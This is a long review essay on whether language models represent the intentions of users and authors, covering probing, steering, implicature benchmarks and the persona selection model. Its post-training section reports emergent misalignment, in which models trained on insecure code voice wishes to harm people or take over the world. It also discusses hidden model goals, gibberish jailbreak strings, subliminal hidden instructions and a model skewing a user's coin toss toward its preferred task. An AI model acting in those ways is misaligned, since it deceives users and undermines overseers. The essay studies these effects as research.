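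A false belief can also change what a speaker means. In *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) built simulations in which one character says something like "Can you open the window?" and a language model chooses the listener's action. In one version, the handle is broken and only the listener knows. The speaker is making a request, and the listener should tell her about the handle. In another, both of them know about the handle, and each knows that the other knows. The same words are now more likely to be a real question about whether the window will still open. The researchers ran 200 such simulations with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old when the paper appeared, and found that it often chose actions that didn't fit the characters' beliefs. A newer model may do much better, but it would still have to infer what the speaker believes about the handle to tell whether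 she wants the window open or only wants to know if it opens.

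## What the person addressing the model wants

Lombardi and Lenci's listener has to decide what the speaker wants before doing anything about the window. A chatbot faces the same problem whenever someone writes to it. A user who says she has finished a birdhouse may want congratulations or a list of its faults, and a reply that offers one will disappoint her if she wanted the other.

To answer a user, an agent model has to infer the user's aims and then produce someone else's words. This is a new requirement, because a model continuing a letter of complaint predicts the words of the same person whose aims it has inferred.

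### Recognition or criticism

In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) looked for representations of what a sender wants, using pairs of messages that end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the preceding clause differs. One sender says he is proud of this one and doesn't usually share what he makes, while the other asks for blunt criticism. The paper is a July 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, and most of the models it studies are small open ones.

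Kwon used 60 objects and eight phrasings of each wish. He trained a linear probe on the activations at the last position before the reply, using seven pairs of phrasings, and tested it on the eighth so that it couldn't succeed by memorising wordings. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's accuracy was 0.74 at layer 6 and 1.00 at layer 24 of 36. A classifier that used only word counts scored 0.48, no better than guessing. The probe reached 1.00 in all six models Kwon studied in full, which came from four families.

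The base versions of two of these models reached 0.99, which suggests that they learned to separate the two wishes by predicting text, as we would expect from Andreas's hypothesis.

Word counts are a weak comparison, though. A classifier that has learned about "blunt" from seven phrasings can't apply that to "candid" in the eighth, so it is bound to do badly. The averaged word vectors that Barenholtz used on the emotion stories place such words close together, and they might do much better than 0.48. The rise in accuracy between layer 6 and layer 24 suggests that the network adds information beyond the vocabulary, but Kwon doesn't report how well static vectors would do.

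Only the senders who want criticism ask for anything, so a probe might also succeed by detecting a request. Kwon wrote another version in which the other senders make a request too, such as asking the model to celebrate with them. The probe still scored between 0.90 and 1.00 at the middle and later layers of four models, compared with 0.69 for word counts.

In all these messages the sender more or less states the wish. Kwon also tried messages that only imply it, where the object is a birthday present for the sender's mother or is going into a portfolio. The probe's accuracy fell slightly, to between 0.87 and 0.95 across the six models, while accuracy from word counts rose to 0.65. A birthday is a warmer subject than a portfolio, so the probe could have been detecting warmth. Kwon therefore wrote warm and neutral messages for each wish, trained a probe on the warm ones and tested it on the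 neutral ones. It scored 0.83 on Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.63 on Llama-3.1-8B. Warmth can't be the whole explanation, because a probe that detected only warmth would score at chance on the neutral messages. But a probe trained and tested within either group was perfectly accurate, so the direction for "wants recognition" seems to shift with the message's tone, and to shift considerably in the Llama model.

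### Replies that ignore the wish

Kwon counted a reply as honouring a sender's wish for recognition if it didn't offer unsolicited feedback. Kwon identified such offers with a list of typical phrases, and the results matched the majority judgement of three human raters on 88% of a sample. Qwen2.5-3B's replies met this criterion only 65% of the time. One reply to such a sender called the news exciting and immediately offered "any feedback or guidance you need".

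Kwon used steering to test whether the represented wish could change the reply. The usual steering direction, a difference between averages, didn't control the behaviour when taken at the layer where the probe did best, and amplifying it tended to produce more unwanted feedback. Kwon then took the direction from the probe's weights and searched for a layer where it worked. At layer 30 of Qwen2.5-3B, half the full dose raised the share of honoured wishes from 65% to 82%, and the full dose raised it to 98%. A larger dose made the replies incoherent. Kwon changed both the direction and the layer, and didn't establish which change mattered.

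| Model | Wish honoured by default | Wish honoured under steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The failure is clear in the first three models. The other three mostly followed the wish already, and their improvements are within the margin of error. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Phi-3.5-mini is one of the smallest models and has the best default score. The models may differ in how readily they offer feedback, a habit that could be part of the assistant persona they acquire in post-training.

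Steering along the probe's direction had slightly more effect than steering along any of 48 random directions of the same length. Over 24 messages to Qwen2.5-3B, steering towards "wants criticism" produced 14 more offers of feedback than steering towards "wants recognition", while the best random direction produced a difference of 13. For another pair of wishes, to have a difficulty heard or to have it solved, the probe scored between 0.71 and 0.86 against 0.57 for word counts, but steering did no better than random directions. So the evidence that models represent a sender's wish covers more kinds of wish than the evidence that the representation affects what the models do.

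The two small Qwen models failed most clearly, but their replies still depended on what the sender wanted, though much less than they should have. They offered feedback to 35% and 40% of the senders who wanted recognition, and to nearly 80% of those who wanted criticism. Kwon's description of the sender's intent as "discarded" when the model composes its reply is therefore too strong. Simulated beginners in chess showed a similar gap between what a network encodes and what it does.

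### The sender's aim or the coming reply

The probe reads activations just before the model starts to answer, so it may detect the kind of reply the model is about to give rather than what the sender wants. The two usually match, because the model gives criticism to most senders who want it.

The best evidence against this reading comes from cases where the model's reply didn't match what the sender wanted. Qwen2.5-3B offered feedback to about a third of the senders who wanted recognition, yet the probe identified what these senders wanted as accurately as it did for the rest. A probe that detected an upcoming offer of feedback would have misclassified them. However, the probe could still be detecting upcoming praise, because an unwanted offer tends to follow some praise, while a reply to "be blunt" probably starts differently.

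Kwon relies more on a geometrical comparison. Kwon used only the model's replies to find the direction that best separated replies that offered feedback from those that didn't. Its cosine with the probe's direction was between 0.09 and 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Random directions gave between 0.01 and 0.09. The low cosine is weaker evidence of a difference than it looks, because two noisy estimates of the same property can also be nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions. Kwon acknowledges that the feedback direction is noisy and claims only that the two are separable.

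Some of the steering results fit the rival reading fairly well, but they also fit the view that the model represents what the sender wants. When Kwon steered towards recognition on messages that asked for criticism, the share of replies that offered feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% in the other, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. A direction that simply suppressed feedback would cause these drops, and so would one that made the model treat the sender as wanting recognition.

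The order in which effects appear across the network's layers favours Kwon's reading. In Qwen2.5-3B, the wish was fully decodable at layer 24, but steering there had almost no effect. Steering began to work at layer 28, where congratulatory openings also first became likely in the model's provisional predictions. This suggests that the information is present before the model forms its reply. Kwon notes that many properties become readable before steering on them works, including some that a model does act on, so the order alone doesn't prove that the model leaves the information unused.

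The result from base models is weaker evidence than it might seem. A base model has not been trained to answer as an assistant, but it still has to predict what comes next, which also depends on what the sender wants.

A cleaner test would make the reply independent of what the sender wants. Researchers could ask the model to count the words in the message and check whether the probe still works. They could also have the model predict what the *sender* writes next. After a list of faults, somebody who wanted criticism might say thank you, while somebody who wanted recognition might go quiet or defend the birdhouse. If the same steering direction changed these predictions as well as the assistant's replies, it would much more plausibly represent what the sender wants.

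### Dividing up the variation in replies

Probing and steering require access to a model's activations, which companies don't give for their most capable systems. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, propose a measure that needs only the replies. On their definition, a model understands users' intent if it meets two conditions:

- **Consistency.** Prompts with the same intent get the same distribution of responses.
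- **Sensitivity.** Prompts with different intents get different distributions.

Since "three" and "3" are different strings but the same answer, they also allow an evaluator to convert each response into a value v, such as a number, before comparing distributions. The variance of v then splits into three parts:

Var(v) = Var_I(E[v | I]) + E_I[Var_p(E[v | p])] + E[Var(v | p)],

where I is the intent and p is a prompt that expresses it. The first part is variation between intents. The second is variation between phrasings of the same intent, and the last is variation between repeated answers to a single prompt. Dividing each part by the total gives three shares that add up to one.

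Suppose some users ask how many minutes a camping kettle takes to boil one cup of water, and others ask about a full kettle. Each question comes in two wordings, all four prompts are equally common, and repeated answers to any one prompt have a variance of 1.

| What the user wants to know | Mean answer, first wording | Mean answer, second wording | Mean for the intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one cup | 2 | 4 | 3 |
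| Time for a full kettle | 8 | 10 | 9 |

1. The overall mean is 6. Each intent's mean is 3 away from it, so the variance due to intent is 3² = 9.
2. Within each intent, each wording's mean is 1 away from the mean for that intent, so the variance due to phrasing is 1² = 1.
3. The residual variance is 1.
4. The total is 11, so the shares are 9/11 for intent, 1/11 for phrasing and 1/11 for residual uncertainty.

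This model mostly responds to what users want to know. Kunievsky and Evans also calculate the share of *explained* variation due to intent, which here is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. That share can mislead on its own because it ignores variation between answers to the same prompt. If those answers had a variance of 100, the share would still be 90%, but intent would account for only 9/110 of the total variation and nobody could rely on the answers. Their index is therefore the harmonic mean of the two shares, which is 0.86 for the original kettle model and 0.15 for the erratic one.

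### Five models in five domains

Kunievsky and Evans had GPT-4.1 write questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, in transport, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. Each question had twelve versions, which served as the intents and differed in one detail, such as whether the user asks about bicycles crossing a bridge in the morning or in the evening. The researchers produced ten phrasings of each question by translating it through a series of languages and back into English. They then collected about 1.77 million answers from three LLaMA models and two Gemma models.

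Intent accounted for about 20% of the variance in LLaMA 3B and 8B, and about 50% in LLaMA 70B and Gemma 12B and 27B. Most of the variance in the two small models was residual, so asking one of them the same thing twice could easily give very different numbers. The three larger models also responded more to phrasing. Gemma 12B did nearly as well overall as LLaMA 70B, which is almost six times its size.

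The results also varied by domain. LLaMA 70B was the most sensitive to intent in transport and in health and nutrition, and Gemma 27B in the other three domains. Phrasing mattered most in social planning. For example, when asked how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends on event coordination, Gemma 27B gave answers of around 40 hours for some wordings and mostly above 100 for others. Phrasing accounted for 69% of the variance on that question and intent for 16%.

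Some of the variation attributed to phrasing may come from changes of meaning in translation. Two people checked 200 paraphrases and judged that 95% and 91% of them kept the original intent, so this is unlikely to explain a result as large as Gemma's. The shares also depend on the choice of versions. If about as many bicycles cross the bridge in the morning as in the evening, a well-informed model should give similar answers to both questions, and its share for intent will be low. The shares are therefore more useful for comparing models on the same questions than as absolute measures of understanding.

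By a similar calculation, the sender's wish had only a modest effect on replies in Kwon's small Qwen models. If we score a reply 1 when it offers feedback and 0 when it doesn't, the wish explains less than a quarter of the variance in scores. Yet a probe could read the wish from the activations almost without error, so a measure based on replies would seriously underestimate what these models represent.

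### Two questions with the same answer

The intents in this experiment are hardly intentions in Grice's sense. Every user wants an estimate, and the versions differ only in what is to be estimated. Kunievsky and Evans accept this consequence of their definition. They say that two users have the same intent if one asks whether a fair coin will land heads, the other asks whether a number drawn from between −1 and 1 is positive, and both want the answer as a 1 or a 0. Both questions call for an even split between the same two responses.

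Grice would distinguish the two users, because one wants to know about a coin and the other about a number. Similarly, one customer might ask how many days she has to return a kettle, and another might ask how many days February usually has. Even if the answer to both is 28, the customers want to know different things. A model that confused the two questions would score just as well on this measure.

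Grice's account also requires the speaker to intend that the audience recognise what she is trying to do. The response-based definition has no such condition, so it applies equally to a search box. That is convenient for testing products, but it makes a good score on a test based on this definition rather weak evidence that a model represents a person.

The researchers remark that two prompts share an intent if they reliably elicit the same distribution of outputs *from the model*, which makes the definition nearly circular. Taken literally, this would give every model a perfect consistency score. The formal definition avoids this by assuming a correct assignment of intents to prompts, which somebody has to supply from outside. In the experiment, the researchers supplied it when they chose the twelve versions.

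The definition also treats all sensitivity to phrasing as a fault, but phrasing is often evidence about the person who chose it, even if it is reasonable to ignore it in questions about boiling times. Kunievsky and Evans use the example of a traveller who could ask the way to Terminal B in several ways. A traveller who writes that she is about to miss her flight might need one short instruction, while one who asks politely about the quickest route might welcome a choice. An agent model should reply differently to these two travellers, but the difference would lower its score unless the evaluator treated the requests as two intents. A high score also does not require the replies to be appropriate. A model that always praised people who wanted criticism and criticised people who wanted praise would satisfy both conditions.

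### Asking a model what somebody meant

In tests of implied meaning, the correct answer depends on what the speaker meant. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) used 600 short exchanges in which someone answers a yes-or-no question indirectly. For example, a man who is asked whether he left fingerprints says, "I wore gloves." For most models, the researchers compared the model's probability for the exchange followed by "which means no" with its probability for the exchange followed by "which means yes".

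Without examples in the prompt, even the best base model was right only 61% of the time, compared with 86.2% for people and 50% for guessing. Models trained to follow varied instructions did better. GPT-4 reached about 82%, and matched people when prompted to reason step by step. Ruis and colleagues concluded that predicting text alone had not produced this kind of understanding, at least at the model sizes they tested.

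This seems to conflict with the 0.99 that Kwon found in base models, and the gap remains in newer base models. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same exchanges with four examples in the prompt, and three more recent base models scored between 67% and 70%. Post-training raised one of them from 67% to about 75% and hardly changed another. But Kwon's task was easier, because it involved only two wishes and the senders mostly stated them. The methods also differ, because Ruis and colleagues needed the model's output to show what the man meant. A base model might represent that he is denying it and still give "yes" too high a probability, since people rarely explain indirect answers in this form. Running a probe on these exchanges would help show whether that happens.

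More recent tests are harder. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) compared invented exchanges with ones from recorded telephone conversations. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) kept a question fixed and changed the situation around it. For example, "Don't you feel cold?" is a request when a timid guest says it to a host sitting by an open window, but in another situation it could be an offer to turn on the heating.

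| Test | Best model | Model's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect answers (Ruis and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 82% | 86% |
| Invented exchanges (Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 81% | 91% |
| Telephone conversations (Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 78% |
| Hard questions in context (Arai and Ren) | OpenAI o3 | 67% | 88% |

The last two rows probably exaggerate how far models are behind. The telephone test had only 50 items, so a few answers either way would noticeably change the score. Arai and Ren chose their 400 hard questions partly because models had disagreed with the human judges on them, and GPT-4o scored 82% on the full collection.

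Other results suggest that some high scores overstate what models can infer. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the speaker's words and asked models only whether the implied statement was true. On items where "some" implies "not all", two models got every one right. The models evidently judged the implied statements plausible without those words, so success on these items doesn't show that they inferred anything from the speaker. The researchers also added remarks that cancel an implication. For example, Aya says that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which implies that Bo could help by buying them, and then adds that Cai must have dealt with it by now. On the telephone conversations, the best model both drew the original inference and then weakened it in 40% of cases, compared with 72% for people.

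Models can miss a speaker's intention, but when they misread the questions in *DRInQ*, they often infer an intention the speaker didn't have. In one example, an older brother confidently asks his younger brother, who is struggling with the groceries, whether he needs help. People took this as a kind offer, but a model chose the interpretation that the younger brother clearly couldn't manage alone.

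### Losing the implied meaning while thinking

Kou and colleagues mainly examined how reasoning before answering affects the way models handle implied meaning. If a speaker says "Some boys play", people usually conclude that she believes not all of them do. Reasoning made this inference, or the similar one from "or" to "not both", less common in 30 of 40 open models. In GPT-5, high reasoning effort lowered the rates of these two inferences by 21 and 19 percentage points compared with minimal effort. But reasoning tended to help with inferences that depend more on context. For example, Qwen3-8B improved by 17.5 points on one collection of indirect answers.

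The researchers also cut the reasoning short at various points and made the model answer immediately. With no reasoning, Qwen3-8B took "some" to imply "not all" in 36% of cases. The figure rose to 52% after 128 tokens of reasoning and fell to 1% by the end. In about two-thirds of the traces, an answer forced early included the implication but the final answer didn't. The model could apparently reach the usual interpretation and then abandon it as it kept reasoning, perhaps because "some" is also strictly true when all the boys play.

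This looks like Kwon's gap between representing an intent and acting on it, but forcing a model to answer early isn't the same as reading its internal state. The literal interpretation also isn't simply a mistake. Two DeepSeek models were exceptions to the pattern, drawing *more* such inferences when they reasoned, and whether reasoning increased or decreased these inferences in Claude models depended on the format of the question.

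A high score on any of these tests would still leave Kwon's problem open, because the tests contain explicit questions about what somebody meant, while a user with a finished birdhouse doesn't ask the model what she wants. Prompts can help. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) found that people rated replies as more relevant and better when the prompt directed the model's attention to implied meaning. Kwon found that the wording matters. Telling Qwen2.5-3B outright what the sender wanted raised the share of honoured wishes from 65% to 93%, almost as high as steering did. Telling it only to consider what the person was looking for reduced the share to 45%, apparently because this prompted the model to offer more help.

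## How post-training changes the simulated writer

Andreas's agent-model hypothesis concerns a model that has to infer from each passage who is writing. An assistant's replies are all supposed to come from one character, and its developers decide what that character should be like. Post-training could determine only which character writes the replies, without changing the model's ability to infer who wrote a text, or it could also change how the model handles everyone else's text.

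### From many writers to one character

The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous author janus, compares a language model to the laws of physics. The laws govern what happens in a world without wanting any of it, and a model can likewise produce a vengeful character without wanting revenge itself. Andreas makes a similar point about his encyclopedia, but he focuses on what a model infers about the writer of a text, while janus focuses more on what happens as the model generates text, which can include simulating processes other than people.

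Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds applied this idea to chatbots in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They describe a chatbot as playing a part, while keeping open many possible parts that fit the conversation so far. A person playing twenty questions chooses an object at the start, but a chatbot can answer every question without choosing one. If the user regenerates its last answer, the chatbot may reveal a different object that also fits its earlier answers. There might therefore be no chosen object for a probe to detect until the game is over.

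Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) do not claim that the general idea in *The Persona Selection Model* is original, but they state it precisely enough to derive predictions about training. They use "persona" to mean a character that a model can simulate. A base model can serve as a crude assistant if its input is a transcript of helpful conversations, fourteen in earlier research, that ends where the assistant should answer. The model predicts what this character would write next. Anthropic's plainer summary, *persona selection model*, calls this "pure roleplay". Marks and colleagues argue that this description still holds after post-training, when the character, whom they call the Assistant, has become much more definite.

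### Training examples as evidence about a character

The formal statement of *the persona selection model* has four parts:

1. Pre-training, the initial training on text, teaches a model a distribution over personas. This includes hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Post-training supplies examples that pair an input x with a response y. Each example raises the weight of the hypotheses on which the Assistant would respond to x with y, and lowers the weight of the others.
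3. The result is a new distribution over Assistants, which the conversation at hand narrows further.
4. The Assistant's traits largely determine what the finished system does.

If c is a possible character, the second part amounts to Bayes' rule:

P(c | x, y) = P(c) P(y | x, c) / Σ_k P(k) P(y | x, k),

where the sum runs over all the possible characters. It is the calculation that a good predictor of Andreas's encyclopedia performs, with one difference. Propositions from set A change the model's estimate of the author only until the article ends, but a training example changes the model's parameters and therefore affects every later conversation.

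Suppose there are only three possible Assistants. One is competent and ethical, one is careless, and one is malicious. Before post-training, their probabilities are 90%, 9% and 1%. Asked for ordinary code, they leave a security hole in it 1%, 20% and 80% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly the estimate can move:

| Insecure answers in training | Competent and ethical | Careless | Malicious |
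|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 26% | 51% | 23% |
| 2 | 1% | 36% | 63% |
| 3 | Under 0.1% | 12% | 88% |

Training adjusts parameters in small steps and doesn't explicitly apply Bayes' rule. Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong for the evidence to claim that post-training is *only* conditioning of this kind. They also allow that post-training can add new abilities. For example, no character in the pre-training data knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the model has to learn during post-training that the Assistant knows it.

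### Insecure code with and without a request

The table simplifies a real experiment. Betley and colleagues trained a model to answer simple coding requests with insecure code, and its answers in conversations unrelated to code began to include desires to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Most of such a model's answers are still harmless, but harmful ones are more common than before the training.

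Marks and colleagues explain the result by asking what sort of person would slip security holes into someone else's program. Such a person might be malicious, bent on sabotage, or just sarcastic, and people like that also tend to say hostile things on other subjects. Training on the code makes the model more likely to simulate all these characters, so it becomes more hostile on other subjects too.

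Two groups, Wichers and colleagues and Tan and colleagues, found that inoculation prompting can prevent this. They altered the users' prompts during training to ask for the undesirable behaviour. A model trained on the same insecure code doesn't become broadly misaligned when the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. If all three characters in the invented example complied with such a request 90% of the time, their probabilities would stay at 90%, 9% and 1% however many examples the model saw.

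This comparison bears more directly on intention than most of the probing studies. The code is the same in both conditions, but the likely reason for writing it differs. A model that had learned only an association between insecure code and hostile talk should have become hostile in both.

A user's request for insecure code might instead prevent the damage by making the code less surprising, in which case the model needn't infer anyone's motives. Training changes a model more when the correct answer is improbable. An obliging assistant already gives insecure code a fairly high probability when a user asks for it, so it has little left to learn, and what it does learn can depend on the request. Without the request, training has to make insecure code probable in general, and a broad change may be the easiest way to do that. Researchers could help distinguish the explanations by comparing two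 prompts that make insecure code equally probable, only one of which gives an innocent reason for it.

Other experiments are harder to explain by surprise alone. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, claiming for instance that the United States had 38 states. The bird names and the number of states are connected by the kind of document or writer in which both occur, not by their meaning. As with the encyclopedia, the hidden variable might be either the document or the writer. A model could infer a date of publication without representing a person who lived then, and inferring a date is different from inferring what a writer intends.

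Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models only on third-person stories about human characters, which contain no direct evidence about the Assistant. According to its subtitle, assistants "Absorb Traits from Human Characters They Resemble". If a story about a generous doctor makes an assistant more generous, the model must use some of the same machinery to represent the doctor and the assistant.

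### Looking for the character inside the model

Several studies have looked for that shared machinery. Wang and colleagues found a feature inside GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment. Misaligned behaviour increased when they amplified the feature and decreased when they suppressed it. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents, so the model seems to have applied a feature it used for villains to the Assistant.

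That is good evidence of reuse, but the feature could represent either bad intentions or a villainous way of speaking, since villains have both. The evidence about sentiment and emotion was ambiguous in the same way. If the feature represents a malicious *person*, it should increase concealment as well as threats, because a malicious programmer who wants his security hole to go unnoticed will describe the code politely.

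Lu and colleagues found a direction, the Assistant Axis, that separates the Assistant from other characters. Helpful, professional human characters lie near the Assistant's end. The same axis exists in base models, where it appears to represent these human characters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that base models also match instruction-tuned ones on emotion probes. Marks and colleagues warn that such evidence may make their account look stronger than it is. If features learned from human text are easier to interpret than features learned in post-training, researchers will find more of the former regardless of the true proportions.

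A model may need post-training before a trait it learned from text appears in its behaviour. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tried to instil desired values from the start of pre-training. The resulting base model chose the answer favoured by those values 52.1% of the time, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary base model, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Most of the benefit appeared only after post-training. The agent-model hypothesis suggests that this is because a multiple-choice question in plain text doesn't identify who is answering, so a base model has to allow for many kinds of writer besides a well-behaved assistant.

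### What would count against the account

Much of this evidence is weaker because researchers found the effects first and explained them afterwards. If training on insecure code had left models harmless, a defender of the account could have said that most people who write insecure code are careless and mean well. Suppose careless programmers in the invented example leave security holes as often as malicious ones, 80% of the time. The probability of a malicious Assistant then never exceeds 10%, however many examples the model sees. This is still a tenfold increase, so the account predicts the direction of the change, but it predicts little about the size unless somebody estimates the probabilities in advance.

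A base model could supply those estimates. Researchers could show it the insecure code, have it continue with a description of the programmer, and use the results to predict what post-training on the code will do. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) similarly examines how much of a post-trained model's behaviour one can understand by querying its base model. One of its test cases is subliminal learning, in which an assistant has secret instructions, such as to love owls and convey this in everything it writes. It reports that base models can detect hidden intentions that classifiers made by prompting a model miss. Predicting the trained assistant's behaviour this way, before anyone has observed it, would be a much stronger test of persona selection than explaining another surprising result afterwards.

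Marks and colleagues discuss several observations that seem to conflict with their account. Assistants that do well at advanced mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its reasoning, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Near-gibberish strings can make models comply with harmful requests, although it is hard to see why such a string would suggest that the Assistant is compliant.

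They reply that a model can simulate a character badly. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may want him to be wrong, or may not know any better. Both are compatible with the author trying to portray him. Only a third kind of explanation, such as the author using the numbers in his dialogue to send coded messages, would count against the view that the text is a portrayal. On this reading, the gibberish disrupts the simulation, much as alcohol might impair the author.

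This is plausible for arithmetic, which models sometimes get wrong whoever they are simulating. But it also makes the account harder to disprove, because human-like behaviour counts as evidence for persona selection while most other behaviour is attributed to the model's limitations. To test whether an error comes from the persona or from a limitation, researchers would need an independent measure of what the model can do. For example, if a model reliably gives the right answer when simulating a bookkeeper and the wrong one as the Assistant, a lack of ability can't explain the error.

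### Whether anything besides the Assistant has goals

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's traits explain everything an AI assistant does. On one extreme view, the underlying model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only when this serves them. Its proponents often draw the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, wearing a friendly mask. On the opposite view, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program, and any goals belong to the Assistant.

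An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism chooses among characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might simulate an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be honest because he doesn't know. The user is misled either way, but in the second case a probe for dishonesty in the character would find none.

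The goals might also belong to an implied author. A novelist can plan for an honest butler to become corrupt, although the butler has no such plan. If a model simulates both the Assistant and a story about the Assistant, someone who understood only the Assistant's present character would fail to predict what happens next. This follows fairly naturally from Andreas's hypothesis, which covers both the writer of a text and the agents mentioned in it.

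Post-training can also affect how a model continues the user's words, as one experiment shows. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who tosses a coin to decide which task to give it. The task is a simple probability problem if the coin lands heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the user reports the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It showed the same preference across 50 versions that varied the tasks and which side of the coin was assigned to each. The base model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%.

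On the shoggoth view, this happens because the model itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences. Alternatively, the model may have learned to predict stories in which things go the Assistant's way, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters it simulates. Marks and colleagues don't think the result does much to decide between these views. It does show that post-training made the model worse at modelling a writer. The words to be predicted were the *user's*, and how a user's coin lands doesn't depend on which task the Assistant would enjoy. The base model predicted this user well, but the assistant let the Assistant's preferences skew its predictions.

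Post-training doesn't always have such effects. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a cat poem without the usual conversation markers, the model continued the text as if the request were a line in a programmer's notebook file. This counts against the stronger versions of the shoggoth view, since a model with its own agenda should presumably pursue it there too. But when they gave Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on making anthrax, again without the markers, the model changed the subject every time. The Assistant's influence on other people's text seems to depend on what the text is about.

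### Telling human writing from a chatbot's

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The texts were chat messages, segments of newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters. The probes were trained to detect the kind of writer, not to identify individuals or their goals, so the comparison reveals little about how well a model recognises writers in general.

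Linear probes separated the human texts from the AI texts well, but so did classifiers that used only words and short phrases. The probes' success is therefore no evidence that the models represent an author in any richer sense. The models' own answers were much worse. The models often rated human texts as more likely than AI texts to be written by an AI.

Laubrock measured the quality of the answers with a statistic from psychology:

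d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of AI texts that a judge calls "AI", F is the share of human texts that the judge calls "AI", and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A judge with no ability to tell them apart scores zero. One who says "AI" for 57% of the AI texts and 43% of the human texts scores about 0.35. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, enough to bring that judge down to guessing. A general reluctance to accuse anyone of using a chatbot wouldn't explain scores below zero, because it would lower both shares without reversing the order.

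In commercial assistants, however, low detection rates partly reflect a reluctance to label text as AI-written. Under every prompt Laubrock tried, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 labeled no more than 7% and 14% of their own chat messages as AI, respectively. Claude's confidence ratings still ranked the messages better than chance (AUC from 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt), so it had some ability to tell AI and human messages apart that its answers didn't show.

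Post-training had the opposite effect on judgements of whether statements containing negations were true. Probes could tell this with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in every model, but several base models didn't use the information in their answers, and post-training corrected them. Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements about news texts to a model's training data. The model's answers improved on the newspaper and textbook texts but became inverted on the chat messages. A small amount of training can evidently determine whether a model's answers match the information it has or reverse it.

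Laubrock could follow the change through successive stages of post-training in two models, and found that it arose when the models learned to imitate example dialogues. Laubrock then swapped layers between the base and trained versions and traced the change to parameters in the early layers. From the middle layers onwards, replacing the activations at positions *after* the text transferred the change between versions, but replacing those of the text itself did not. So at those layers the trained model still represented the text much as the base model did, but used that representation differently when it reached the question.

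This resembles Kwon's finding that a small assistant could represent a sender's wish for recognition and still offer criticism. In Andreas's terms, post-training can change how a representation affects the output (C2) while leaving most of the representation in place (C1). But asking a model who wrote a text only indirectly tests how it uses that information when continuing a text.

### Imitating a particular author

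Imitation is closer to what Andreas had in mind, because it requires a model to write as somebody else. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six commercial assistants three product reviews by one Amazon customer and asked for a new review, in the same style, of another kind of product. They did this for 100 customers, chosen because their style varied little from one review to the next. A separate network measured the distance in style between the new review and the originals. An imitation counted as successful if this distance was below the threshold that best separates pairs of human reviews by the same person from pairs by different people.

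| Assistant | Successful imitations | Exact sentence matches with the originals, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 |
| Claude Opus | 2.5% | 11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 2 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 |

Gemini's lead probably comes mostly from copying. When Gupta and Ishihara compared one half of each customer's own reviews with the other half, they found only 58 identical sentences across all customers. A more detailed prompt that forbade copying reduced Gemini's total of identical sentences only to 690. In one sentence, Gemini kept a customer's joke about a kitchen appliance and replaced the brand name.

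In *PERSONALBENCH*, Sawant (2026) ran a similar test with 50 bloggers. Qwen 3 32B wrote posts after seeing examples of a blogger's work, after reading a description of the blogger's style, or with no information about the blogger. On a scale of stylistic similarity, two sets of posts by the same blogger scored 0.756 on average, and sets by two different bloggers scored 0.626. The generated posts scored between 0.484 and 0.508 against their target bloggers, so they were less similar to the target than a random other blogger's posts were.

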